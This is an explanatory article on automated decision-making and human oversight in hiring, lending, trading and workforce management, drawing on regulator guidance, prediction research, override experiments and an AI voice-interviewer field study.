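# Automated decision-making and human judgement in hiring, lending, trading and management

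## What it means for a system, not a person, to decide

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions that an employee would otherwise make, such as whether an applicant gets an interview, whether a borrower gets a loan, when to sell a block of shares, or who works on Saturday. The software may be a one-line rule or a large neural network. A person is still involved in most of these settings, but it is often hard to tell from outside the organisation, and sometimes from inside it, how much that person decides.

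The stakes differ between the four roles. A hiring decision controls access to an income, and a lending decision can control access to a home or to working capital. In algorithmic management, software does some or all of what human managers did, such as scheduling, monitoring and evaluating workers, and it can set a worker's shifts and pay or end the job. In its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, lists automated recruitment, the automatic refusal of online credit and a pay rate that an algorithm resets for each shift as decisions with significant effects on a person. A trading order concerns a price and a quantity rather than a person's application, and the danger is to the stability of the market, because a burst of bad orders moves prices for people who did not place them. That danger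 grows with shared-model dependence, in which many firms rely on the same or similar models, so their errors coincide.

The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that even before computers, organisations rarely left decisions such as hiring and lending to one person's judgement. They introduced rules and procedures, partly to prevent officials from being arbitrary or inconsistent, an account of bureaucracy that goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. Software took over decisions that these rules had already constrained. The rules still left people some discretion, which is the room to decide a case on grounds that no rule fixes in advance. The chapter illustrates the value of discretion with a system for assessing people who needed a state-provided caregiver. The system had a field for foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for one person because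 that person was an amputee.

### Decisions and recommendations

A decision is automated when a system produces an outcome for a person or firm and the outcome takes effect without anyone judging the individual case. Decision support is a score, ranking or recommendation that a system gives to a person, who then decides.

The same software can make some decisions and only support others. Suppose a lender's model scores every applicant from 0 to 100. The lender refuses everyone below 40 and approves everyone above 60, and no employee looks at either group. Those decisions are automated, and 40 and 60 are cut-offs, the scores at which the outcome changes. Applicants in between go to an underwriter, who sees the score and decides for herself. That range is the manual-review band, where the model only supports a decision. If the lender drops the lower cut-off to 30, the underwriter also decides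 on applicants who score between 30 and 40, even though the model hasn't changed.

So the label depends on what happens after the output appears and has little to do with technical sophistication. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* separates three things that organisations automate. Sometimes programmers translate an existing written rule into code, such as a minimum qualification for a job. Sometimes a model is trained to copy the informal judgements that people made in the past, as essay-marking software copies human graders. And sometimes a model is used to find a new rule in the data, such as which features of past borrowers were associated with repayment. A credit scorecard, which adds up points for a borrower's characteristics, can be of this last kind and still be simple.

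A decision made by a written rule may count as automated in ordinary language but not in law. The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* gives the example of a tool that rejects everyone who answers "no" to a question about the right to work in the UK. In the ICO's view, this is not automated decision-making in the legal sense, because a human fixed the response to a yes-or-no answer in advance. This view has some merit, since whoever wrote the rule knew exactly whom it would exclude, which nobody can say of a weighted personality score. But an applicant who ticks the wrong box by mistake is still refused without anyone considering the case, so the refusal is automated under the plain definition above.

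Language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, make it harder to tell whether a person or a system has decided. An older model gives a manager a number and leaves them to work out what to do about it, whereas a language model proposes an action and supplies the reasons. Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that once busy managers routinely receive proposals with plausible justifications, decision support begins to work as "delegated judgement". A chatbot only answers a request, but an AI agent plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal, so the same system may make a prediction, turn it into a recommendation, choose and then carry out the choice. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on keeping those four steps separate. This is sensible because a firm can put a person between any two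 of them.

Some figures from finance, now two years old, show how far firms have gone along this range. Three quarters of the firms in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, were already using AI. According to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*, 55% of the uses that firms reported involved some automated decision-making. About a quarter of those were semi-autonomous, with people overseeing critical or ambiguous decisions. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous. These are percentages of uses, not decisions, and a single autonomous system that checks card payments could make more decisions in a day than a lending department makes in a year.

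### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers say a human is "in the loop" when a person must approve each case before it takes effect, so cases wait while that person is away. They say a human is "on the loop" when the system acts while a person watches and can step in, so cases go through even if that person is away.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) describes the second arrangement in causal terms. By default the process produces a decision without the human's contribution, but she could intervene to prevent, modify or override it. Oddly, this implies that a supervisor who studies every output and agrees with all of them has the same effect on the outcomes as one who is asleep. The paper accepts this and treats the value of careful watching as a separate, normative matter.

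The "loop" metaphor comes from control engineering and fits decision systems poorly. In a remotely operated machine, a sensor feeds a controller, the controller moves an actuator, and the sensor picks up the result. An engineer can insert a person into that circuit. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that decision systems have no such circuit, because information arrives from many places and nobody routinely expects the outcome to flow back to them. An employer that rejects an applicant, for example, does not usually find out how well she would have done the job. A person "in the loop" of a hiring process may therefore not get the feedback a loop is meant to provide when the process goes wrong.

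*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three traditions. In aviation the human prevents unintended harm, in autonomous weapons the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning the human's responses help to train the model. Anyone who supervises an AI agent now takes on all three roles.

A human in the loop formally has more authority than the system, but may approve its decisions with a single click, many times an hour, and give each one little scrutiny.

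### The right to decide and the power to

Economists distinguished formal authority from effective control long before the current software existed. Formal authority is the official right to make or sign off a decision. Effective control is the practical ability to change an outcome, which takes information, time, skill and permission. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) modelled how different people can hold each one, and called effective control "real authority".

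In the model a superior and a subordinate must choose a project. The superior learns enough to judge the options with probability $E$, and the subordinate does so with probability $e$. If the superior is informed, she picks her own favourite, worth $B$ to her. If she is not, but the subordinate is, she accepts his proposal, which is worth $\alpha B$ to her on average, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far his interests match hers. Informing herself costs her $g_P(E)$. Her expected payoff is then

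$$u_P = E B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E).$$

The middle term represents the rubber stamp. With probability $(1-E)e$, the subordinate chooses and the superior, who could overrule him, does not, because she knows less than he does and would probably pick something worse. Overload makes this more common because a superior with too many matters to decide has less time to learn about each. $E$ then falls, and she endorses projects she would have rejected had she looked into them.

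Aghion and Tirole's model applies fairly well when the subordinate is a scoring system. A reviewer who properly studies one case in ten and accepts the system's output on the rest has formal authority over every case but effective control over only a tenth. The analogy is weaker in one respect, because the superior in the model defers to someone who has studied the decision, whereas a reviewer may defer to a system whose accuracy she has no way of knowing.

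When a firm rents software, Park describes layers of control in which the vendor trains the model towards certain values, the client firm writes the prompts and workflow, and the user asks the question. Only the vendor can change the training. In Park's tests on 20 two-option business scenarios, a model trained this way was markedly less able to switch its recommendation when the circumstances provided a legitimate reason to. A manager can still ignore the advice, but it may be harder to get the system to make the best case for the other option, and the manager is unlikely to know that.

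The formal right to override an automated system can mean little in practice, as Poland's employment service shows. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to override it, meaning they could make a decision that departed from its output. But they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the EU's data protection supervisor, describes the case.

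Even a reviewer with information and power may not use them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets four conditions for effective oversight: the power to change what happens, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Australia's Robodebt scheme failed the last condition. It matched tax records against what welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two disagreed. According to TechDispatch, employees were responsible for validating the notices and could in theory have stopped the bad ones, but management's targets rewarded volume, and many employees passed the notices along without properly reviewing them.

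### Four questions

For any process that mixes people and software, four questions give a reasonable measure of how far the software has displaced human judgement.

1. Who forms the first judgement of the case?
2. How often does a person change it?
3. Does that person have the information, time and permission to change it?
4. Who sees the cases that the system removed?

It matters whether the system or the person judges first, because a person who sees a score before reading the file already has that score in mind as she reads. The score also tends to determine which file she opens first.

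Override rates are easy to count, but they mislead whether they are low or high. If reviewers change one case in a hundred, the system may be very good, or the reviewers may suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. A high rate doesn't prove sound judgement either, since people also show algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's output even when it is better than their own judgement. In 2019 the ICO was already asking firms to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with a system and could not demonstrate that they had assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). This approach is right because an override rate means little until someone has checked the reviewers' working conditions.

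Organisations most often overlook the cases removed from human review. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, studied decisions made in several stages and noted that a process can have plenty of human input overall while some people get none. An early automated step can also rule out outcomes that a human could otherwise have chosen later. Reviewing the paper for Jotwell, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt thought that perhaps the most significant problem was that the law focuses on the last decision and ignores how earlier steps affected the available choices.

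### A thousand applications

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs at a company. A system scores the applications and rejects 800. A recruiter reads the remaining 200, hires 10 and turns down 190.

The company can truthfully tell the public that a human made all ten hires. But the system alone rejected 800 of the 990 people turned down, or 81%, so the claim that "a human makes the final decision" is false for most rejections.

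The system formed the first judgement in all 1,000 cases. Nobody changed its decisions on the 800 because nobody read those applications. The recruiter's 190 rejections did not override the system, which had only passed those applications on for reading and had never recommended hiring the applicants. At five minutes an application, the recruiter needs about 17 hours to read the 200. Reading all 1,000 would take 83 hours, more than two working weeks, which is presumably why the company bought the system.

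If 5% of the system's 800 rejections were mistakes, it would have removed 40 good candidates, four times the number hired. The recruiter would not discover this in her daily work, because she sees only the other 200 applications. Those might be excellent, and she might be careful, fair and well trained, but she would still have no evidence about the 800 she never saw.

Having a person confirm the system's rejections changes little. Suppose the company switches off automatic rejection and the recruiter dismisses the 800 in bulk without opening their applications. A person has now formally decided every case, but the same people are rejected. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a similar employer, whose tool marked candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager was trained to review all the scores, but concentrated on the greens, looked at some ambers and glanced at the reds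 before rejecting them. The ICO classed the red rejections as solely automated. It also classes rejections this way when candidates clear a pass mark but rank too low for anyone to read their applications. If the recruiter in the example read only the top 60 of her 200 and dismissed the other 140 by rank, the system would account for 940 of the 990 rejections, or 95%.

An employer can sincerely misdescribe its own hiring process. The ICO contacted 37 employers during 2025, and most of those it spoke to thought they were unlikely to be making automated decisions as the law defines them. After looking at how they worked, the ICO concluded that 16 probably were, according to the *Introduction* to its recruitment findings. This does not mean that 43% of British employers do the same, because the ICO had picked firms that seemed likely to use such tools. Its *Recruitment rewired* also stresses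 that the firms took part voluntarily and that this was not an audit.

The same ambiguity is now before an American court. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software, and every one rejected him. In June 2026 a federal judge let his discrimination case against Workday proceed (Montgomery, 2026, *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*). Workday maintains that its software evaluates qualifications and does not make hiring decisions. That may well be true for the people its customers hired, but for someone in Mobley's position it depends on whether anyone at those companies opened his application.

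## When a formula decides better than an expert

The main reason to delegate a decision to software is accuracy, though software is also faster and cheaper than people. Psychologists have compared expert predictions with statistical ones since the mid-twentieth century, and the statistical ones have usually been at least as accurate. Many of the formulas that beat the experts were very simple.

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making forecasts about people, such as whether a student would pass a course or a prisoner would reoffend after release. An expert can study the information and form a judgement, or a clerk can put it into a formula or table and read off the answer. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two methods, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

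Grove, Zald, Lebow and colleagues (2000) compared formulas with experts on a larger scale in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, they were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the experts were clearly better in only 6% to 16%. Experience didn't close the gap, and the experts did relatively worse when they had interview material to work from, which is a concern for employers who hire by interview.

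The rest of the studies were roughly ties. A tie is still a good result for the formula, because applying the formula to one more case costs almost nothing.

### Bias, noise and missing information

Experts do worse than formulas partly because their judgements are inconsistent. An underwriter may judge the same file differently on Monday and on Friday, whereas a formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs. The formula's weakness is that it does not account for anything outside those inputs.

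A little arithmetic shows how the two weaknesses trade off. Suppose an expert predicts how well applicants will perform in a job, on a scale of 0 to 100. Her bias $b$ is her average error, for example because she rates everyone too generously. Her noise $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of her errors around that average. For the formula, let $r$ be the standard deviation of whatever its data leave out, and assume that it has no bias of its own. The mean squared error, which is the average of the squared gaps between prediction and outcome, is then

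$$\text{MSE}_{\text{expert}} = b^2 + \sigma^2, \qquad \text{MSE}_{\text{formula}} = r^2.$$

With a bias of 5 and noise of 10, the expert's error is 25 + 100 = 125. A formula with a residual $r$ of 9 has an error of 81, so it is more accurate than the expert. If the formula's data are poorer and its residual is 12, its error is 144 and the expert is more accurate. The errors are equal at a residual of about 11.2.

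Most of this expert's error is noise, so training her out of her bias would only reduce the total to 100, still worse than 81. Averaging her predictions with a second expert's would reduce it more. If the second expert has the same bias but makes independent random errors, the noise variance halves and the total falls to 25 + 50 = 75, which beats the better formula. But the employer has to pay two experts to read every file.

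Meehl himself described a case in which the expert should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor knows that he has just broken his leg. In practice, though, people who are free to depart from a formula tend to see such exceptions in too many cases.

### When an override helps

Suppose a system makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and gets 90 right. A reviewer overrides 20 of the 100 decisions, including all 10 errors. She fixes the 10 errors but also reverses 10 correct decisions, so the accuracy is still 90%.

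A less perceptive reviewer lowers accuracy. One who overrode 20 decisions at random would expect to correct two errors and reverse 18 correct decisions, bringing accuracy down to 74%. Even if she caught eight of the errors, four times as many as expected by chance, accuracy would be 86%, still lower than the formula's on its own.

Overriding a yes-or-no decision raises expected accuracy only if the system is more likely to be wrong than right about that case. Overriding more than twice as many cases as the system gets wrong must lower accuracy, even if the reviewer catches every error. For a system that is right 99 times in 100, the limit is two overrides per 100 cases. A more accurate system leaves fewer errors for a reviewer to correct, and it is hard to stay attentive when errors are that rare.

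This arithmetic gives every mistake the same weight. If wrongly refusing someone does five times as much damage as wrongly approving someone, a reviewer who corrects one wrong refusal but makes two wrong approvals reduces the total damage, even though accuracy falls.

### Managers who overruled a job test

Some of the best evidence on overrides in hiring comes from *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015), which studied 15 firms that recruited for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test of skills, personality and fit for the job, which rated applicants green, yellow or red. They encouraged hiring managers to consider the colour but let them hire whomever they preferred.

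The median worker at these firms left after 99 days, the first several weeks of which were paid training. Because the test reached different locations at different times, the economists could compare hires made with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer.

They then measured how often managers went against the test. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one in the same pool went unhired, or a red one while a yellow or green went unhired. They divided the count by the largest number of exceptions possible in that pool. The average rate was 22%.

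A manager might make exceptions because she knows something that the test doesn't capture, or because she is biased or mistaken. Hoffman and colleagues model her as valuing a candidate at

$$U = (1-k)\,a + k\,b,$$

where $a$ is the candidate's worth to the firm, $b$ is anything else that attracts the manager, such as a shared hobby, and $k$ is the weight she gives it. Better private information and a higher $k$ both lead to more exceptions, but they have opposite effects on the quality of her hires. If exceptions came only from better information, the managers who made more of them would hire better workers.

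Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired workers who stayed about 6% less time. Within the same applicant pool, yellow applicants whom a manager passed over for a red one, but who got a job there in a later month, stayed about 12% longer than the red applicant. Green applicants passed over for a red one and hired later stayed about 14% longer.

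The economists found no sign that exceptions raised output per hour much, which might have been a reason for these managers to accept higher turnover. They had output data for about a quarter of hires.

This was not an experiment, since managers were not randomly given more or less freedom. The data also don't record job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green applicant declined would appear to have overruled the test. But the result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where that is less likely to have happened.

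### Merchants and car parts

A car parts retailer had a tool that flagged underperforming products for removal from particular stores. Its merchants, the buyers who decide what the stores stock, rejected more than half of the proposed removals. To find out whether the merchants were right, the company followed their overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random, for 12 months and across more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

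Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) report in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. For products new to the market, however, overrides raised profitability by more than 23%, according to George Mason University. A new product has no sales history for a tool to learn from, but a merchant can ask the supplier how it is selling elsewhere. The overrides still reduced profitability overall because new products were only a small part of the range, and merchants often overrode the tool on products where they had no such private knowledge.

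A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite result. Letting merchants change the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm raised profit by 4.92% compared with leaving the algorithm alone (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*).

In their web appendix, they work out when such a change makes a forecast more accurate. Let $\varepsilon$ be the algorithm's error and $\eta$ the merchant's change. The variance of the new error is

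$$\operatorname{var}(\varepsilon+\eta) = \sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \sigma_\eta^2 + 2\operatorname{cov}(\varepsilon,\eta).$$

The term $\sigma_\eta^2$ is the noise the merchant adds by changing the forecast at all. The covariance is negative if she tends to lower forecasts that were too high and raise those that were too low. The variance falls only if $\operatorname{cov}(\varepsilon,\eta) < -\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_\eta^2$, so a merchant who knows something useful can still make the forecast worse. In this experiment the changes added about 2,360 to the variance and removed about 4,130, so they clearly improved the forecast.

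The tenth of products with the highest margins accounted for about two thirds of the net benefit from the merchants' changes to the forecasts, and the changes reduced profit in parts of the low-margin half. Yet among established products, the merchants changed 79% of the low-margin forecasts, nearly the same share as the 82% they changed among high-margin ones.

People may do better when they correct an algorithm's inputs than when they veto its output, but the two experiments don't establish this because they involved different tools and tasks. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed a wider range of data, about 147,000 forecasts from six studies, and found that human adjustments typically helped for only just over half of products. Upward adjustments were more likely to do harm than downward ones.

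### Combining people with AI

In experiments, people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis of 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. The differences were $g = 0.64$ and $g = -0.23$ respectively, where Hedges' $g$ is the gap between two average performances in units of standard deviation. The combinations fell short of the better one even though the two together ought to beat either one if people and software make different mistakes.

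The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both ($g = 0.46$), but when the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own ($g = -0.54$). One group of researchers had used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves, but did not test this.

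A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the study. Decision support in hiring and lending usually leaves the final decision to a person too. This design works badly when the software is better than a firm's staff, which is when the firm has a reason to buy it.

Those experiments mostly predate today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) revisited the question in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find 420 papers on generative AI and extract their results. Again, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone ($g = -0.35$), although only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons could test the second result. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, but the studies differed in so many other ways that the division of work may not be the cause.

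*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) raises a reasonable objection to the 2024 result. Only 10 of the 74 papers behind that result included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Without that feedback, people can't easily tell when the AI is reliable. Combinations of people and AI did somewhat better where people got feedback ($g = 0.12$, against $-0.17$ without it), but the evidence is tentative, and no experiment had varied the feedback itself. The finding is also of limited use to employers, who may wait months to learn how a hire turned out.

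### What the comparisons miss

All these comparisons depend on a recorded outcome, and the expert may have been pursuing something else. Hoffman and colleagues measured mainly how long people stayed. That was sensible for a job with one repetitive task and no teamwork, but they warn that a manager's private knowledge may be more useful in skilled work. Even in retail, Kesavan and colleagues found that a more accurate forecast is not necessarily more profitable.

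To include this problem in the earlier arithmetic, suppose the formula with a residual of 9 predicts a recorded outcome that runs 7 points above what the employer cares about. Its error against the real goal is 81 + 49 = 130, so the expert, at 125, is now slightly better. The formula's consistency does not reduce this error. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that a coach who always picks runners by the colour of their sneakers is perfectly consistent but has no good reason for the choice.

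Outcomes are also missing for everyone the decision-maker turned away. In experiments with loan officers, for example, refused borrowers have no loan to repay. This can distort the comparison in either direction. If managers hire red applicants only when they spot something exceptional in them, those hired will look better than red applicants in general, and the test will seem less useful than it is. But if an expert is good at spotting hopeless cases that the formula would have accepted, the data won't show that she was right to reject them.

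Researchers can partly get round this problem. The comparison with passed-over applicants helps, although it covers only those who got a job later. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed statistical tools for the same problem in bail decisions, where nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the judges made overrides no better than random. So missing outcomes do not seem to account for the poor record of overrides, at least in bail decisions. But about one judge in ten did no worse than the algorithm, and a court would want to identify those judges before taking discretion away from all of them.

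Formulas also fail when conditions change. A residual of 9 is an estimate from past cases, and a recession or a new kind of applicant could raise it to 12, making the expert better again. Some failures are so obvious that anyone who looked would have stopped them. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention pricing algorithms that put a $23 million price on a textbook and priced thousands of other products at £0.01, which cost many small vendors up to £100,000.

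When a hiring score becomes slightly less accurate for everyone, a reviewer who reads one file at a time is unlikely to notice, because no single score looks wrong. To detect the change, the employer has to keep comparing scores with later job performance, which requires hiring some low-scoring applicants to see how they perform.

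## Hiring: from application to offer

A job application can go through half a dozen decisions before an offer, and an employer can automate any of them. The table describes a process with software at every stage. In practice, employers skip some stages, merge others or leave some to people.

| Stage | What goes in | What the system produces | What a person sees | Rejections nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
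| Advert | The employer's chosen audience and the platform's data on its users | A selection of people to show the advert to | Totals of views, clicks and applications | People who never saw the advert |
| Knockout questions | Answers on a form, such as "Do you have a driving licence?" | Pass or fail | Usually only those who passed | Everyone who failed, including anyone who misread a question |
| CV parsing and ranking | The CV and the job description | A structured record and a match score | A list, best match first | Everyone below the point where the recruiter stops reading |
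| Tests | Answers and sometimes response times | A score or a colour band | The score, often beside a pass mark | Those under the pass mark, if rejection is automatic |
| Automated interview | Live or recorded speech | A recording, a transcript and sometimes a score | Any of these | Low scorers under a cut-off, and people who gave up partway |
| Shortlist | Scores from the earlier stages | A recommended group | The people in that group | Those left off it |
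| Offer | The finalists' files | Often nothing | The whole file | Usually none |

Selection starts before anyone applies. An employer that buys an online advert picks an audience, and the platform then typically shows the advert to the people in that audience who seem most likely to respond, based on past clicks and applications. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of 40 works on recruitment software, Zhao and Wei (2026) warn that such data reflect a mixture of whether people saw a job, wanted it and were qualified for it. If few women saw earlier adverts for warehouse work, few will have clicked on them, and a model trained on those clicks will underestimate women's interest.

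Errors also carry over from one stage to the next. A parser turns a CV into fields such as job titles, dates and skills. If it misses a qualification because of an unusual page layout, the ranking model scores the applicant as unqualified. The recruiter may not read far enough down the list to see the applicant, and if she does, she sees a low score and has no reason to suspect a parsing error.

Small error rates add up over a long process. Suppose that each of five automated stages wrongly removes 5% of the good applicants who reach it, and that the errors are independent. The share of good applicants who survive all five is $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$, so the employer loses 23% of them, although an audit of any single stage would find a loss of only 5%.

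### Filters, rankings and language models

Some hiring software applies a fixed filter, such as a minimum of three years' experience. Everyone who meets the condition passes, however many people apply, and the employer can tell rejected applicants exactly what they lacked.

A learned ranking orders applicants using patterns in past data, such as which applicants recruiters contacted. An applicant's result therefore depends on who else applies. Suppose a recruiter reads the top 200 applications, and one applicant always ranks a quarter of the way down the list. If 400 people apply, she is 100th and the recruiter reads her application. If 1,000 apply, she is 250th and the recruiter does not reach it, though neither her CV nor the model has changed. The employer never chose the cutoff score, which depended on how many people applied and how many applications the recruiter read.

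A language model can assess free text against instructions in ordinary English without being trained on the employer's past hires, but someone still has to turn its assessment into an outcome. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, compared several ways of doing this for interview answers. In the simplest, the model scored each answer from 1 to 4 on three criteria. Candidates averaging 3 or more advanced, those averaging 1.5 or less were rejected, and those in between, the manual-review band, went to further assessment.

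The choice of rule can reverse the result. A candidate with marks of 4, 4 and 1 averages 3 and advances. Alsayed tested a stricter rule that rejects applicants for clear evidence of bad practice on any one criterion, which could reject the same candidate. When evidence is missing, the stricter rule sends the applicant to further assessment, because someone who never mentions handling complaints may still be good at it. An average can't distinguish missing evidence from bad evidence if the model gives low marks for whatever an answer leaves out. Alsayed used invented answers and reference judgements prepared with AI help, so the study illustrates how the rules behave but doesn't establish which one picks better staff.

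One application may pass through all three kinds of software. According to Zhao and Wei, systems in use have kept keyword search, fixed filters and human review while adding newer models. Some now include AI agents that search for candidates and draft messages to them. None of the 40 works established that a system can safely make the final employment decision.

### How many employers use AI to hire

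Published adoption figures are a poor guide to how employers use AI in hiring, because "uses AI" can cover anything from drafting an advert to rejecting applications unread. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) puts adoption at more than 80% of US employers, counting any that use recruiting or screening tools "in some capacity". It traces the figure through Reuters to court filings. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of just over half of US firms. Figures this far apart for the same country probably count different things.

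Avery and colleagues cite estimates of 94% to 98% for the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, repeat a figure of 99%, but for "algorithms and AI", which could include an ordinary keyword search. These companies get far more applications than a typical employer, so little can be inferred from them about a firm with 50 staff. HireVue, which sells interview software, puts use in human resources and recruitment at seven companies in ten, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, but this is weak evidence because a vendor gains from making its product look normal.

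Counts of employers using particular features are more informative. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, but they don't necessarily have its AI switched on. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that applicants suing the company submitted declarations about roughly 600 employers, and that by Workday's count 112 of these, about 18%, had enabled at least one of the three disputed features. Workday made this count as the defendant, and it covers only employers that its opponents happened to name. The ICO's count, which found probable automated decision-making at 16 of 37 British employers, is no more representative, but it covered how employers used the output.

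### When an AI asks the questions

A large experiment in the Philippines tested an AI voice agent as an interviewer, while people still made the hiring decisions. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that finds customer service staff for American and European companies. Between March and June 2025 the firm received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 to an interview with the AI agent and 13,557 to one with a human recruiter, and it offered the remaining 13,396 a choice between the two.

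The voice agent was a language model connected to speech recognition and a synthetic voice. It identified itself as an AI at the start of the call and followed the same guide as the recruiters, which covered up to 14 topics such as experience, schedule and willingness to commute. Applicants then took a test of language and reasoning. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the recording, transcript and test scores and decided whether to make an offer. The experiment automated the gathering of information, so its results are not evidence for letting AI decide whom to hire.

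Before the interview, though, an algorithm had already given online applicants an "engagement score" for the amount of detail they provided, and the firm had screened out those below a threshold. The experiment didn't vary this step, so it provides no evidence on whether the firm was right to turn them away.

| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
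|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Were still employed a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

The firm's recruiters had not expected this. When Jabarian and Henkel surveyed them, 48% predicted worse retention after AI interviews and only 13% predicted better.

The AI group had the higher retention figure because more of its applicants started work. Among those who started, 82% were still there a month later in both groups (626 of 763 after human interviews, and 2,172 of 2,653 after AI ones). This is reassuring for the employer. If AI interviews had merely led recruiters to lower their standards, the extra hires would probably have left sooner than the others, and in the first month they didn't.

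Jabarian and Henkel attribute the extra offers mainly to better information. The AI interviews covered 6.8 topics on average, against 5.5 for the human ones, and half covered ten or more, against a quarter of the human ones. In the July 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) keep the 12% figure, add that the people hired were no less productive, and put more weight on consistency. Differences in how recruiters interview add noise to what the employer learns, and the AI reduced that noise while still adapting to each applicant. Formulas have the same advantage over experts, but here it applies to asking the questions.

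The design does not rule out other explanations. Recruiters judged the interviews they had conducted themselves, as well as AI interviews they had taken no part in. No group had one person interview and another decide, so some of the effect may come from separating the two jobs, which a firm could do without AI. Speed may also have helped, because AI interviews took place much sooner and these applicants often apply to several firms at once.

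Interviewers also make some decisions while gathering information. Human interviewers were much more likely than the AI to end a call early because the applicant failed some requirement, such as living close enough, and so rejected the applicant on the spot. When the AI conducted the interview, the recruiter who reviewed the file made more of these judgements.

At the firm's walk-in sites, recruiters gave AI-led interviews slightly higher marks than human-led ones, 2.01 against 1.90 out of 3, but relied on those marks less. An interview score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by about 10 percentage points after a human interview and by about 7 after an AI one. Recruiters gave more weight to the language test after AI interviews. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that they also needed about twice as long to review an AI-led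 interview. So the firm saved time on scheduling and interviewing, but the delay shifted to the recruiters' review.

Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% picked the AI over the recruiter. In a Pew poll mentioned by ITPro, by contrast, two thirds of Americans said they did not want to apply for a job via AI. However, the AI was available immediately and the recruiter was not. Satisfaction was about the same in both groups. 5% of AI interviews ended because the applicant would not talk to a machine, and technical failures affected another 7%.

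The applicants who chose the AI had somewhat lower test scores, averaging 3.14 out of 6 for language against 3.37 for those who chose a person. An employer could therefore treat the choice itself as a signal of ability. Jabarian and the economist Pëllumb Reshidi modelled what would happen if firms did this. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* reports that weaker applicants would do worse than under random assignment, even when everyone knows what the choice reveals.

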